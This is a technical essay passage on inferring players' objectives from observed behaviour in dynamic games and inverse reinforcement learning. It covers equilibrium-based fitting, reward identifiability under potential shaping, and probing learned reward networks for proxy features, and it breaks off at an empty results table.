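At an equilibrium, the derivative of J₁ with respect to x₁ should be zero. At the measured speeds it is 2·1.2 + 2·0.5·(1.2 − 3) = 0.6. Residual methods look for the parameters that bring such derivatives as close to zero as possible. In *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023) explain that this is attractive because, if the analyst sees all states and actions exactly and the costs are linear in their weights, the equilibrium conditions are linear equations in the unknowns, with a separate set for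 each player. For exact speeds of 1 and 3, driver 1's condition is 1 − g − 2w = 0, which doesn't involve driver 2's preferences. The analyst never has to solve the game, but she has to treat the measurements as exact and know every player's actions, while a camera typically records only positions.

Peters and colleagues therefore treat the true trajectory as another unknown. They search for the cost parameters, states and actions that together make the measurements as probable as possible given the sensor's noise, while requiring the trajectory to satisfy the equilibrium conditions exactly. These conditions help to fill in what the sensor missed, because only some accelerations are compatible with every agent minimising its own cost. However, unknown weights now multiply unknown states, so the problem is non-convex even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and the result can depend on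 the starting guess.

In simulated traffic, Peters and colleagues recovered preferences such as desired speed and collision avoidance more accurately than residual methods did. The first version of their method, in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021), recovered parameters close to the true ones under heavy noise. Both studies could test the inferred costs, and not only the predictions, because the fitted costs had the same named terms as the simulated drivers' costs, which nobody can arrange for human drivers.

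The remaining approach measures how much each player could reduce its cost by changing only its own action. At the measured speeds, driver 1 could save 0.06 by slowing from 1.2 to 1, and driver 2 could save 0.007 by speeding up to 3.07. Goktas and colleagues call the total (0.067 here) the exploitability. They treat the fit as a min-max problem, choosing cost parameters to minimise the total and each player's deviation to maximise it. They prove that this problem can be solved efficiently if each player's potential saving is convex in the parameters.

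Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, study the same total as a loss function. Computing it doesn't require solving the whole game, because finding each player's best deviation is a single-agent problem with the others' recorded actions held fixed. Feik and colleagues prove that the loss is convex when the costs are linear in their parameters and that, under further conditions on the game, a small loss guarantees a small prediction error.

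For the speed game with w = v, their theorem works out as

squared prediction error ≤ total possible saving / (1 − w)

With w = 0.5 and a saving of 0.067, the squared error can be at most 0.13, and it is actually 0.04. In this example, the bound becomes useless as w approaches 1, the point at which the drivers care as much about each other's speed as about their own preferred speed. This matters because strong interaction is the main reason for using a game.

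Feik and colleagues tested the suboptimality loss on 20 simulated firms selling in 7 connected markets. They drew 50 random games and fitted each to 20 noisy equilibria. With little noise, their method predicted new equilibria about as well as an established method based on slopes. When the noise passed roughly 5% of the size of the equilibrium quantities, the slope method's errors rose sharply, while those of the suboptimality loss grew only gradually. In the high-noise setting, more data made the slope method's predictions worse. The slope method could reduce the violations in inconsistent data by flattening the fitted costs, which moves them towards a useless constant solution. Feik and colleagues add that a model can predict perfectly and still have the wrong parameters.

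With a neural cost, the possible saving is still zero exactly when the recorded behaviour is an equilibrium, but the convexity proof no longer applies. The search for a player's best deviation can also get stuck in a poor local minimum of the network. The measured saving is then too small, so the costs appear to explain the behaviour better than they do.

### Passing a gradient through an equilibrium

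Fitting a network by comparing predicted with recorded trajectories requires knowing how the equilibrium moves when a parameter changes. Suppose that w, driver 1's concern for matching speeds, rises slightly from 0.5. If driver 2's speed stayed at 3, driver 1's speed would rise at a rate of 1.33 per unit of w. But driver 2 responds by speeding up a little, which raises driver 1's speed further. Differentiating both equilibrium conditions and solving the two resulting equations gives the full rates, 1.5 for driver 1 and 0.5 for driver 2. If the recorded speeds are 1.2 and 3, the squared error changes at a rate of 2·(1 − 1.2)·1.5 = −0.6 per unit of w, so the update should raise w. When a network replaces the term w(x₁ − x₂)², the calculation includes one more factor, the effect of each network parameter on the slope of that term, which backpropagation computes.

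The analyst can also differentiate through the solver's steps. A simple solver for the speed game has the drivers take turns responding to each other. Starting from x₁ = 0, driver 2 picks 2.67, driver 1 answers with 0.89, driver 2 moves to 2.96 and driver 1 to 0.99, which is already close to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Every step is an ordinary formula, so the analyst can backpropagate through the sequence as through the layers of a network. *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2025) uses this approach.

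Either way, the gradient describes only the equilibrium that the solver reached. Suppose the merging driver goes first in the recordings but yields in the solver's equilibrium. The update will then change the costs to reduce the mismatch, even if the current costs are right and have another equilibrium that matches the recordings exactly.

### Where the network goes

Peters and colleagues remark that each player's whole cost could be a neural network, though they chose linear costs because these are easier to interpret. A network for the whole cost can represent any mixture of private goals and reactions to others, but it does not separate the two. A more limited option is to use a network only for the interaction term, the part of the cost that depends on other players, and to represent private goals separately. Alternatively, a network can take the scene as input and output weights for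 hand-written cost terms, so the weights keep their meaning.

An interaction network seems to offer a compromise. If the data can separate the interaction cost from the rest of a driver's cost, an analyst could at least read the network's output as the driver's penalty for coming close to others.

### Private aims and regard for others

Suppose the analyst knows exactly that driver 1 chose x₁ = 1 when her neighbour drove at x₂ = 3. Her equilibrium condition, 1 − g − 2w = 0, has a line of solutions. With g = 1 and w = 0, she likes driving 1 m/s over the limit and ignores her neighbour. With g = 0 and w = 0.5, she would prefer to keep to the limit but drives faster because her neighbour does. Both explanations fit the observation equally well, and a thousand recordings of the same situation would not distinguish them.

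Observing a different situation can distinguish the two drivers. If the neighbour drives at x₂ = 5, the driver who ignores him stays at 1, and the one who wants to match him drives at 2.5/1.5, or about 1.67. The comparison is fair if the neighbour is a different person in more of a hurry. But if he sped up because the road had dried, driver 1's own preferred speed may have gone up too, and a driver who ignores the neighbour (w = 0) but whose preferred speed had risen from 1 to 1.67 would produce the same data. The analyst needs changes that affect the neighbour without affecting driver 1's preferred speed, and ordinary traffic recordings don't label them.

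Some preferences about other players' actions have no effect on behaviour. If we add 10·x₂² to J₁, driver 1 strongly dislikes fast neighbours. But in a one-step game she takes x₂ as given, so the extra term is a constant in her decision and her best response doesn't change. The same holds in an open-loop game where her actions have no physical effect on his car. Equilibrium behaviour in such games shows how other players' actions change what a player does, but not how much she minds those actions. A plot of a learned interaction cost against the other driver's speed may therefore show a relationship that the data didn't constrain.

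### A neural interaction cost for five agents

Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, put the network in the interaction term. Agent j's cost is

Jⱼ = sum over the other agents k of the expected value of ℓ(j's behaviour, k's behaviour) + D(πⱼ ‖ π̄ⱼ)

Here π̄ⱼ is a solo policy, which Sun and Murphey train first by imitating each agent's recorded track as if the others were absent. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign, and it grows as agent j departs from its solo policy. The interaction loss ℓ is a neural network that all the agents share.

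This objective gives ℓ a definite unit. When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent j's best policy is proportional to the solo policy times exp(−expected ℓ). Differences in ℓ therefore change the odds between trajectories just as cost differences did for the merging driver.

Sun and colleagues use the solo policy to generate 100 candidate trajectories for each agent, all with equal starting weights. The solver goes through the agents in turn, lowering the weights of candidates with a high average loss against the other agents' candidates, and repeats. The training error is the weighted average squared distance between the candidates and the trajectory the agent actually took. Backpropagation through all these steps adjusts ℓ, a network with three hidden layers of 256 units.

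The agents in the experiment were simulated discs. Five of them started on a circle with a radius of 4 m and headed for the opposite side, so their straight paths all crossed in the middle. The researchers generated 50 demonstrations with iLQGames, a standard program that computes local equilibria from known costs, and cut them into 16,900 pairs of past and future movement. Training ℓ took 14 minutes. In each of 100 test trials, a robot using the learned policy replaced one of the five agents. Sun and colleagues report these collision rates on the benchmark:

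| Robot's policy | Collisions |
|---|---|
| iLQGames with every agent's true cost | 0% |
| iLQGames with the right formula but guessed weights | 2% |
| Learned interaction loss | 1% |
| Learned interaction loss, noisy positions | 2% |
| Solo policy only | 8% |
| iLQGames without the collision term | 17% |

The robot with the learned loss also kept farther from the other agents than the robot with only the solo policy did. Its cost was close to that of the true-cost robot, as measured by the cost function that the other agents assumed it had. If each rate comes from 100 trials, the difference between 1% and 2% is one collision, but the improvement over the solo policy is probably real. Sun and Murphey call the results preliminary. The demonstrators were programs that compute equilibria, so the experiment did not test whether the equilibrium assumption suits people.

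Neither paper tests what the learned loss means. The setup would have allowed it, because the researchers wrote the simulated agents' costs themselves:

100·λ·(distance from the straight path)² + 1000·(1 − λ)·(intrusion within 0.7 m of another agent)²

The true interaction cost is zero when the agents are more than 0.7 m apart. Sun and colleagues could have checked whether ℓ levelled off beyond that distance by plotting it as they moved one trajectory away from another.

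There is reason to expect a poor match, because the solo policy learns from agents that were already avoiding one another. It can therefore learn their habitual detours, leaving ℓ to account only for the rest of the avoidance. The collision rates are consistent with this, since the solo policy had fewer than half as many collisions as iLQGames without the collision term. The ambiguity between g and w arises here too, with the solo policy in the place of g.

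The agents also differed from one another. The researchers drew λ between 0.1 and 0.9 for each one, so the ratio of the safety weight to the path weight ranged from 90 down to about 1.1. One shared network cannot represent that range and at best describes some kind of average agent.

Another problem is that Sun and colleagues train with the average squared distance as an approximation to the likelihood, but minimising it can produce different behaviour from maximising the likelihood. Suppose that, in the same situation, half the agents pass 1 m to the left of an obstacle and half pass 1 m to the right. A policy that copies this split has an average squared distance of 2 m². A policy that always goes straight down the middle has an average of 1 m², so it has the lower training error. The size of ℓ therefore doesn't measure how consistently the agents avoid each other, unlike the size of the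 costs in the exp(−cost) model. These problems matter little for Sun and Murphey's aim, which was only to make a robot that doesn't bump into people.

### Guarantees when the costs are quadratic

Shared rules can also hide private aims. If a driver must stay at least 20 m behind the next car and stops exactly 20 m behind it, she may have wanted that gap or any smaller one. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) addresses this problem for games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs, Gaussian noise and known, shared linear constraints. It derives equations for all the costs that produce a given equilibrium, along with a multiplier for each constraint, which is positive only when the constraint restricts the players. From these, an analyst can in principle tell whether a car turned sharply because its driver wanted that path or because the rule against collisions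 forced the turn.

Even for this restricted class, the equations can have several solutions. Ren and Kamgarpour's algorithm selects one, and the researchers leave the question of when the costs are unique to future work. In 100 random three-player games, the selected costs closely reproduced the players' policies and trajectories. The researchers do not report how close the costs were to the true ones.

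They prove a guarantee about reusing the costs when the dynamics change, but only for games without the shared constraints. If the dynamics and the estimated costs are each off by at most a small ε, the resulting change in the players' true costs is at most proportional to ε. The constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the square of the number of steps, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the change scales with ε than for estimating how large it will be.

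In one test, costs were fitted for three small wheeled robots on a laboratory floor and then used on other surfaces. The average change in cost was 0.77 on the original floor, 2.46 on paper and 6.13 on fabric, a rise of about 8.7 per unit of error in the dynamics. On a wet floor, where the wheels slipped and the robots did not move, it was 42.25.

The proof holds even if the fitted costs differ from the true ones, as long as both produce the same behaviour in the original setting (up to the estimation error), because neither set of predictions can then change much when the dynamics change a little. The same is true of the two explanations of driver 1's speed. If her neighbour drives at 3.1 instead of 3, one predicts a speed of 1 and the other 1.03, so it would be hard to tell from a small change in conditions which of them is wrong.

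## Does behaviour determine the objective?

Recordings of other situations can show which of the two explanations of driver 1's speed is right. But an objective can stay ambiguous even when the analyst knows exactly what the agent does in every state. Different rewards can produce the same behaviour, and the analyst also has to assume how the agent chooses actions based on a reward. Most of the theory uses rewards instead of costs, so higher numbers are better here.

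### Potential shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward without changing which policies are best. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters, s′, and pays the potential of the state it leaves, s. Over a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted extra terms add up to

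[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) from the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and if Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. So shaping changes the total reward of every trajectory that starts in s₀ by −Φ(s₀). Every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The proof does not use the transition probabilities, so the result holds in any environment with the same γ.

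Suppose an agent can move from A to B and from B to a goal G, where the task ends. It can also wait. With γ = 0.9, it gets a reward of 1 for moving from B to G and 0 for everything else. Now shape this reward with Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(A) = Φ(G) = 0:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9·5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Move from B to G | 1 | 1 + 0.9·0 − 5 = −4 |
| Wait at B | 0 | 0 + 0.9·5 − 5 = −0.5 |
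| Total from A, going straight to G | 0 + 0.9·1 = 0.9 | 4.5 + 0.9·(−4) = 0.9 |

An agent with the shaped rewards still goes to the goal, even though someone who read those rewards as preferences would conclude that it likes B and dreads the goal. Waiting at B for ever would give it −0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, whereas going to the goal gives it −4. Going is better by 1, the same margin as under the original reward.

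### What noisy choices reveal

A noisy-rational agent follows the softmax rule, so its choice probabilities satisfy

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

An analyst who knows the probabilities therefore knows how much better one action is than another in the same state. She learns nothing about the overall level of Q in that state. She can pick any number V(s) for each state and set

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · expected value of V(s′)

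Then Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s), and since V(s) is the same for all actions in a state, the softmax rule gives back π. With V = 0 everywhere, the reward is log π(a | s), which fits any behaviour by restating it. Any other V adds potential shaping to that reward, with Φ = −V.

Two reward functions over states and actions produce the same noisy-rational policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang states this theorem and credits it to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and, in the language of machine learning, to Cao and colleagues (2021). With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 rewards to find, but the choice probabilities provide only 400 independent constraints. One number per state therefore remains undetermined, however long the analyst watches.

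Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also let the reward depend on the next state, which adds another way for rewards to differ without changing behaviour. Suppose braking on a wet road leaves a 5 m gap or a 15 m gap with equal probability. Rewards of −3 and −1 average −2, and so do rewards of −4 and 0. The driver decides before she knows the outcome, so only the average affects her choice. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution among next states, and a positive scale factor. Noisy-rational behaviour leaves open only the shaping and the redistribution, so it determines the ranking of all policies in the environment where the analyst observed it. Their proofs assume finitely many states and actions, but Schlaginhaufen and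 Kamgarpour extend identifiability results to continuous ones, such as gaps and speeds.

Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals less about an agent's objective than behaviour that is occasionally suboptimal. If a driver brakes every time, the analyst learns that braking is best for her, but not whether she would rather swerve or hold her speed. Skalse and Abate show that, outside the trivial case of one state and two actions, there are always reward functions that share the same optimal actions but rank the remaining policies differently. If the driver occasionally swerves and occasionally holds her speed, the analyst can infer how she ranks the two from how often she does each, provided that her rarer choices follow the softmax rule.

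### When the environment changes

Two rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another, which matters because a learned reward is supposed to stay valid when circumstances change. For example, an agent with γ = 0.85 that is given the shaped reward from the table never enters G, because waiting at B for ever has a return of −0.5/0.15, or about −3.3, which is higher than the −4 for entering G. Under the original reward, the same agent would still go straight to the goal. If the potential at B were 50 instead of 5, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.89 would be enough to keep the agent away from G.

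Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in general. If actions affect what happens next and the discount factor changes at all, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include pairs that come arbitrarily close to ranking policies in opposite orders. The same is true if any transition probability changes. For example, better tyres might raise the chance of the 15 m gap on the wet road to 90%. The average reward for braking would then be −1.2 under one of the two compatible rewards and −0.4 under the other.

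This result is consistent with Ren and Kamgarpour's guarantee for quadratic games, in which a small change in the dynamics makes only a small difference. For any single reward, a small enough change does have a small effect. But the potential can be arbitrarily large, so however small the change is, some compatible reward is large enough to magnify its effect. How badly a particular network transfers depends on the potential it learned, which the theorem does not predict. If an analyst keeps the network's outputs small, transfer should go better than in the worst case.

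### Ways to narrow the set

Cao and colleagues showed that watching an agent in several environments helps determine its objective. An experimenter cannot set a person's discount factor γ, but can effectively lower it from 0.9 to 0.85 by ending the task with probability 1/18 after each step. If the agent still heads for G, that rules out the shaped reward in the table. No set of environments removes all the ambiguity, because adding the same constant to every reward does not change behaviour in a task without an end.

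Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Shaping must then add the same amount to every action in a state, or the result would depend on the action. If one action leads from s to x and another leads from s to y, then Φ(x) must equal Φ(y). When such links connect all the states, Φ must be constant, and the reward is fixed up to an added constant. Kang gives the general condition, which also covers random transitions. The rewards in Wulfmeier and colleagues' grids depended only on the state, but the merging driver's cost also depends on her acceleration, which is an action.

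Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state, which they call an anchor. In John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine. If the anchor's reward is 0, the value of each state has to satisfy

V(s) = −log π(anchor | s) + γ · expected value of V(s′) after the anchor

This equation has exactly one solution, which the analyst can find by repeated sweeps like those used to solve for a policy. The formula for r(s, a) then gives all the other rewards.

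Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it leaves every pattern of choices possible. This is true, but the numbers it produces are only as meaningful as the anchor. In the example, if the analyst sets the reward for waiting to 0 in both A and B, she recovers the original reward. If the agent instead gained 4.5 on reaching B and lost 0.5 with each wait there, it would behave the same way, and she would wrongly recover the original reward again.

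### Can a network learn the split?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to separate the reward from the shaping during training. It uses two networks, g for the reward and h for the potential, and combines them into a score for each transition:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

The score goes into a classifier that estimates whether a transition came from the expert or from the policy that the algorithm is currently training:

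probability that it came from the expert = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Training alternates between adjusting g and h so that the classifier better distinguishes the two sources, and improving the policy, with f − log π(a | s) as its reward, so that its transitions look more like the expert's. If the policy matches the expert, the best possible classifier gives every transition a probability of one half, which requires exp(f) = π(a | s), or f = log π(a | s).

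So far the algorithm has found only the expert's choice probabilities. If a driver brakes in 73% of cases, f for braking is log 0.73, or about −0.31. Kang points out that economists get the same information directly from choice frequencies. Interpreting g as a reward is justified only if f can be split into g and h in just one way.

Kang works out when it does. For a reward that depends only on the state, in an environment without chance, the softmax rule implies

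log π(a | s) = r(s) + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

which has the same form as f. If the states are also sufficiently connected and training reaches the exact match, then h equals V plus some constant c, and g equals the true reward plus (1 − γ)·c. The split fails if any of these conditions does:

- If g can also depend on the action, it can absorb any amount of shaping, and infinitely many splits fit equally well.
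- If chance affects the next state, f varies with the outcome while log π(a | s) does not, so an exact match is usually impossible. A later variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaces h(s′) with its expected value under a learned model of the environment. According to Kang, this removes the mismatch but does not by itself make the split unique.
- If the states fall into separate groups, each group can have its own constant. Suppose an environment alternates between day and night with every step. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every day state and subtracting 1.11 from that of every night state changes nothing about behaviour, and g could look as if the agent disliked the dark.
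- If training stops short of the match, f partly describes the policy in training instead of the expert.

Merging traffic violates at least two of these conditions, because the driver's cost depends on acceleration and other drivers are unpredictable. An analyst can still train g and h on merging data and may get a good policy, but has no grounds for treating g as the driver's reward just because the algorithm's designers meant it to be.

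### When the assumed link is wrong

All of these results assume that the analyst knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioural model and ask which errors in it are harmless. Getting the noise scale wrong is harmless because it only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. For the softmax models, they prove that no other error is sure to preserve the ranking of policies. If the analyst needs only the best policy, more errors are harmless under one version of the softmax model, in which the agent expects to choose perfectly later on. The real agent then only has to take the best action most often and every other action sometimes. If the model assumes perfect behaviour, no errors are harmless.

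An error in the assumed discount factor, γ, can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.8 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and another reward ten steps later. The later reward must be worth 1/0.8¹⁰, or about 9.3. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.9 calculates 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.9, and so underestimates the later reward by more than two thirds. Skalse and Abate prove that no error in γ is small enough to guarantee a small error in the reward. For people, there may be no correct γ, since much behavioural research suggests that they do not discount by a constant factor per step.

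They prove the same for errors about the dynamics. A driver may leave 40 m of space because she overestimates her stopping distance. If the analyst assumes that she knows how well her brakes work, he will mistake her false belief for a preference for more space. The analyst's mistakes about which options the agent considered have a similar effect. If she never noticed an earlier gap in the traffic, an analyst who assumes she did will infer that she chose to avoid it.

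Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward, but this theorem is less alarming than it sounds because its proof relies on agents that are nearly indifferent between their options. An agent with a reward difference of 0.01 between two options picks the better one 50.25% of the time. With 1,000 recorded choices, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the analyst can easily infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such rewards are unlikely in practice and that it would be natural to exclude them.

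These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that a typical fit fails. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. If that pattern is common, a better model of how people choose is worth having even though it will never be exactly right.

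### Planner and reward together

The analyst could try to learn the behavioural model along with the reward instead of assuming it. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that this cannot work without further assumptions, even if the analyst prefers simple explanations. They describe an agent as a pair made up of a reward and a planner that turns rewards into policies. A pair explains the behaviour if its planner produces the observed policy when given its reward.

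A driver who always keeps a large gap may want space and be competent at getting it. She may also want to crash but always do the opposite of what would achieve it. Or she may want nothing and have a planner that keeps large gaps regardless of its reward. These combinations of objective and planner can predict the same behaviour in every situation, including unrecorded ones, so more data will not distinguish them.

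Choosing the pair with the shortest description would probably not identify the true one. The perverse pair is the competent pair with two signs reversed, so its description is only a few symbols longer. The zero-reward pair is even harder to exclude. Its description consists of the policy, a zero reward and an instruction to ignore the reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour can be used to compute the policy, so its description cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The zero-reward pair is therefore almost as short as any explanation can be. The true pair is probably longer, because it also has to specify what the person wants and how she falls short of it.

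The analyst therefore has to add an assumption that no amount of behaviour could supply. For the driver who wants to crash, the analyst can reasonably assume that people are not systematically perverse. The choice is harder when both explanations are plausible. A driver who reads her messages at every red light may value staying in touch, or she may want to stop reading them and keep failing. Her driving record fits both explanations, but whether a system should help her read the messages or help her stop depends on which is true.

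Some researchers build known human tendencies into the planner. Evans and colleagues (2016) modelled agents whose discounting is not constant, and Singh and colleagues (2018) modelled agents who are sensitive to risk. This reduces the error in the behavioural model, but the analyst must still decide which tendencies are biases and which are preferences. Shah and colleagues (2019) instead learned the planner from data, in a separate step from learning the reward. An analyst can do this by watching people in tasks with a known goal, such as a game with a score, and assuming that they plan the same way elsewhere. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties.

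People's comparisons of short clips are another source of evidence, and they can even expose potential shaping. A judge might see one clip of the agent moving from A to B and another of it waiting at A. Under the original reward, both clips score 0, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts an even split. Under the shaped reward, the clips score 4.5 and 0, so the formula predicts that 99% of judgements will favour the move. But this works only if the judge scores just what happens within each clip. If she prefers the move because B is closer to the goal, her answers will support the shaped reward even though she cares only about reaching G. So inferring a reward from comparisons also requires an assumption about how a person's judgements relate to what she wants.

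### What one state's score means

The number a network assigns to a single state or move is therefore not, by itself, evidence of what the agent values. Entering G gets −4, for example, even though the agent seeks G. If the behavioural model is right, behaviour does constrain the difference in Q between actions in the same state, and the difference in total reward between routes with the same start, end and duration.

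Shaping also changes the exchange rates computed from a network's gradients. In the merging cost, an extra metre of gap at 10 m lowers the cost by about 0.4 per step. For a driver whose gap stays constant, adding shaping with a potential of 10 per metre of gap and γ = 0.95 changes the cost by 9.5·gap − 10·gap = −0.5·gap, so an extra metre now appears to lower the cost by about 0.9 per step. The shaping term offsets this difference whenever the gap widens or narrows, so the best policy does not change.

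A linear cost with a few features mostly avoids this problem, because few potentials produce a shaping term that is a weighted sum of squared speed error, squared acceleration and 1/gap. The linear cost is unique only because the analyst excluded the alternatives when she chose the features. A large network can represent almost any potential, and which one it learns depends on the starting parameters and the training penalties, so two runs can learn different potentials while predicting the same driving.

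### Planning for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose to accept the ambiguity and limit the harm it can do. They treat each piece of evidence, such as a demonstration or a comparison, as a constraint on the reward. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and proceed as if it were the truth. Lazzati and Metelli instead define a loss for the task at hand and choose

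the option x that minimises the largest loss of x over all rewards in the feasible set

Suppose two rewards fit a driver's record, and an engineer has to choose a setting for the driver's assistant. The cautious setting has a loss of 0 under the first reward and 10 under the second, and the brisk setting has the reverse. A moderate setting has a loss of 3 or 4, depending on the reward. Optimising for either reward alone means choosing the cautious or the brisk setting and risking a loss of 10. The worst-case rule picks the moderate setting, because its loss is at most 4. Lazzati and Metelli observe that many imitation algorithms already follow this rule in effect. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is also of this type, since it holds whatever the true weights are.

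They use the worst case because they have no probabilities for the rewards in the feasible set. An analyst who has them could minimise the average loss instead. But behaviour that two rewards predict equally well cannot change the odds between them, so her answer would depend on the odds she started with.

The smallest achievable worst-case loss also measures how little the evidence helps with a given task. Lazzati and Metelli call it the uninformativeness of the evidence. The same recordings can be enough to choose a policy on the road where the analyst made them but nearly useless on a different road. Lazzati and Metelli restrict rewards to values between 0 and 1, which rules out the enormous potentials behind the most extreme transfer failures, but the loss can still be too large to accept. The analyst then needs more evidence or must accept a weaker guarantee. So far, Lazzati and Metelli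 have a complete algorithm only for estimating how strongly an agent prefers one policy to another, which they tested in a small proof-of-concept experiment.

The rule can also be used to choose a reward, with distance from the true reward as the loss. It then selects the centre of the feasible set, which Lazzati and Metelli show can lie outside the set. The safest reward to give a planner may therefore be inconsistent with the evidence about the agent.

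## What does inspecting a trained reward network reveal?

An analyst may learn little about what an agent values from the score a network gives to one state, but she can run the network on as many states as she likes, including ones nobody recorded. She can change one input slightly, blur part of an image or invent a whole scene, and see what happens to the reward. This is post-hoc explanation, which means probing a finished model without changing its design.

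Researchers have inspected trained policies much more than trained reward networks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024, and sorts them by whether they explain an agent's policy, a sequence of its interactions or a single action. It does not include the learned reward among these targets. Michaud and colleagues believed in 2020 that they were the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods directly to reward functions. Most experiments that inspect reward networks directly date from 2020 to 2024 and use small networks in games and simulations, so they are better evidence of what kinds of fault occur than of how well inspection would work on a large network today.

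### Three ways to probe a network

Gradient saliency uses the derivative of the reward with respect to each input. If the input is an image, each pixel has one derivative. The analyst can plot the sizes of these derivatives as a second image, where brighter pixels mark the places where a small change would alter the reward more.

However, the map describes only the effects of small changes. For example, the hidden unit that outputs max(0, 10 − gap) feeds into the merging driver's cost with a weight of 0.8. At a gap of 12 m, its derivative is zero, so a saliency map would show the gap as irrelevant, but the unit would add 4 to the cost if the gap shrank to 5 m.

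To make an occlusion map, the analyst blurs one patch of the image, runs the network again, records how much the reward changed, and repeats this for each patch. Blurring removes information about exactly where an object is and, if the input consists of several video frames, about how it is moving. These larger changes suit large images, where an object covers many pixels and no single pixel matters much.

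A counterfactual input is a scene that an analyst makes by hand to test an idea. In the example of the driver whose dashboard light comes on whenever she brakes, the analyst can give the network braking without the light, or the light without braking, and see which earns the reward. Michaud and colleagues recommend using saliency to suggest hypotheses and counterfactual inputs to test them, because counterfactual inputs take longer to construct. They also tried several more elaborate attribution methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, which performed poorly in their setting.

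All these methods look only at how the output depends on the input. (Toolkits such as *reward-lens* (2026) also examine the internal components of a reward model, but they are for models that score text.)

### A reward for the absence of a goal

Michaud and colleagues trained their networks to predict reward from an expert policy's transitions, each labelled with the correct reward. This task is easier than inferring a reward from demonstrations or comparisons, and it uses no human data, so any faults in the networks cannot come from noise or bias in such data.

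In the first experiment, an agent moved around a small grid, represented as an 11 × 11 greyscale image. A goal block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The reward was 1 when the agent moved onto the block, covering it, and 0 otherwise. The network received two images, s from before the move and s′ from after it. It needed both to apply the true rule, because the agent hid the block on arriving and only s showed where the block had been.

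The saliency maps were bright for s′ and nearly dark for s, so the network could hardly be comparing the two images. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a different rule, outputting 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in s′ and 1 if none is. In normal play the two rules give the same answers, because the block disappears only when the agent is standing on it.

They tested the guess with scenes that could not occur in the game. When they removed the block, the network's output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached anything. With two blocks and the agent standing on one of them, the output was close to 0, although the correct reward was 1. With many blocks, it was strongly negative. The saliency maps had shown where the relevant information was, but the invented scenes were needed to establish how the network used it.

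This apparently serious fault did little harm when Michaud and colleagues moved the network to a new grid with blocks in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a block and slightly negative otherwise, so nearly all of its values were wrong. But reaching a block was still the best thing to do, and policies trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

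Michaud and colleagues describe a grid where the fault would matter. It contains an object that makes all the goal blocks vanish when the agent touches it. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn a true return of zero. An analyst who knows the learned rule can predict this failure, but only if she first thinks of such an object.

### Reading the score

The second experiment used two Atari games, with a reward of 1 whenever the player scored. The networks took in the four latest frames as 84 × 84 greyscale images, and Michaud and colleagues used occlusion maps to find which regions most affected the networks' output. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the most important region was usually the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it was the score display.

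The difference came from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates the score at the same moment as it gives the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting that the digits have changed, without being able to read them. Breakout updates the score one step later, too late for the network to use the change to predict the reward.

When Michaud and colleagues hid the score, the Breakout network's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest network's outputs became very noisy, as the maps had suggested. They then trained policies on each reward for 10 million steps, with the score shown and with it hidden. The learned rewards all came from networks trained with the score visible. The table gives each policy's true return.

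| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
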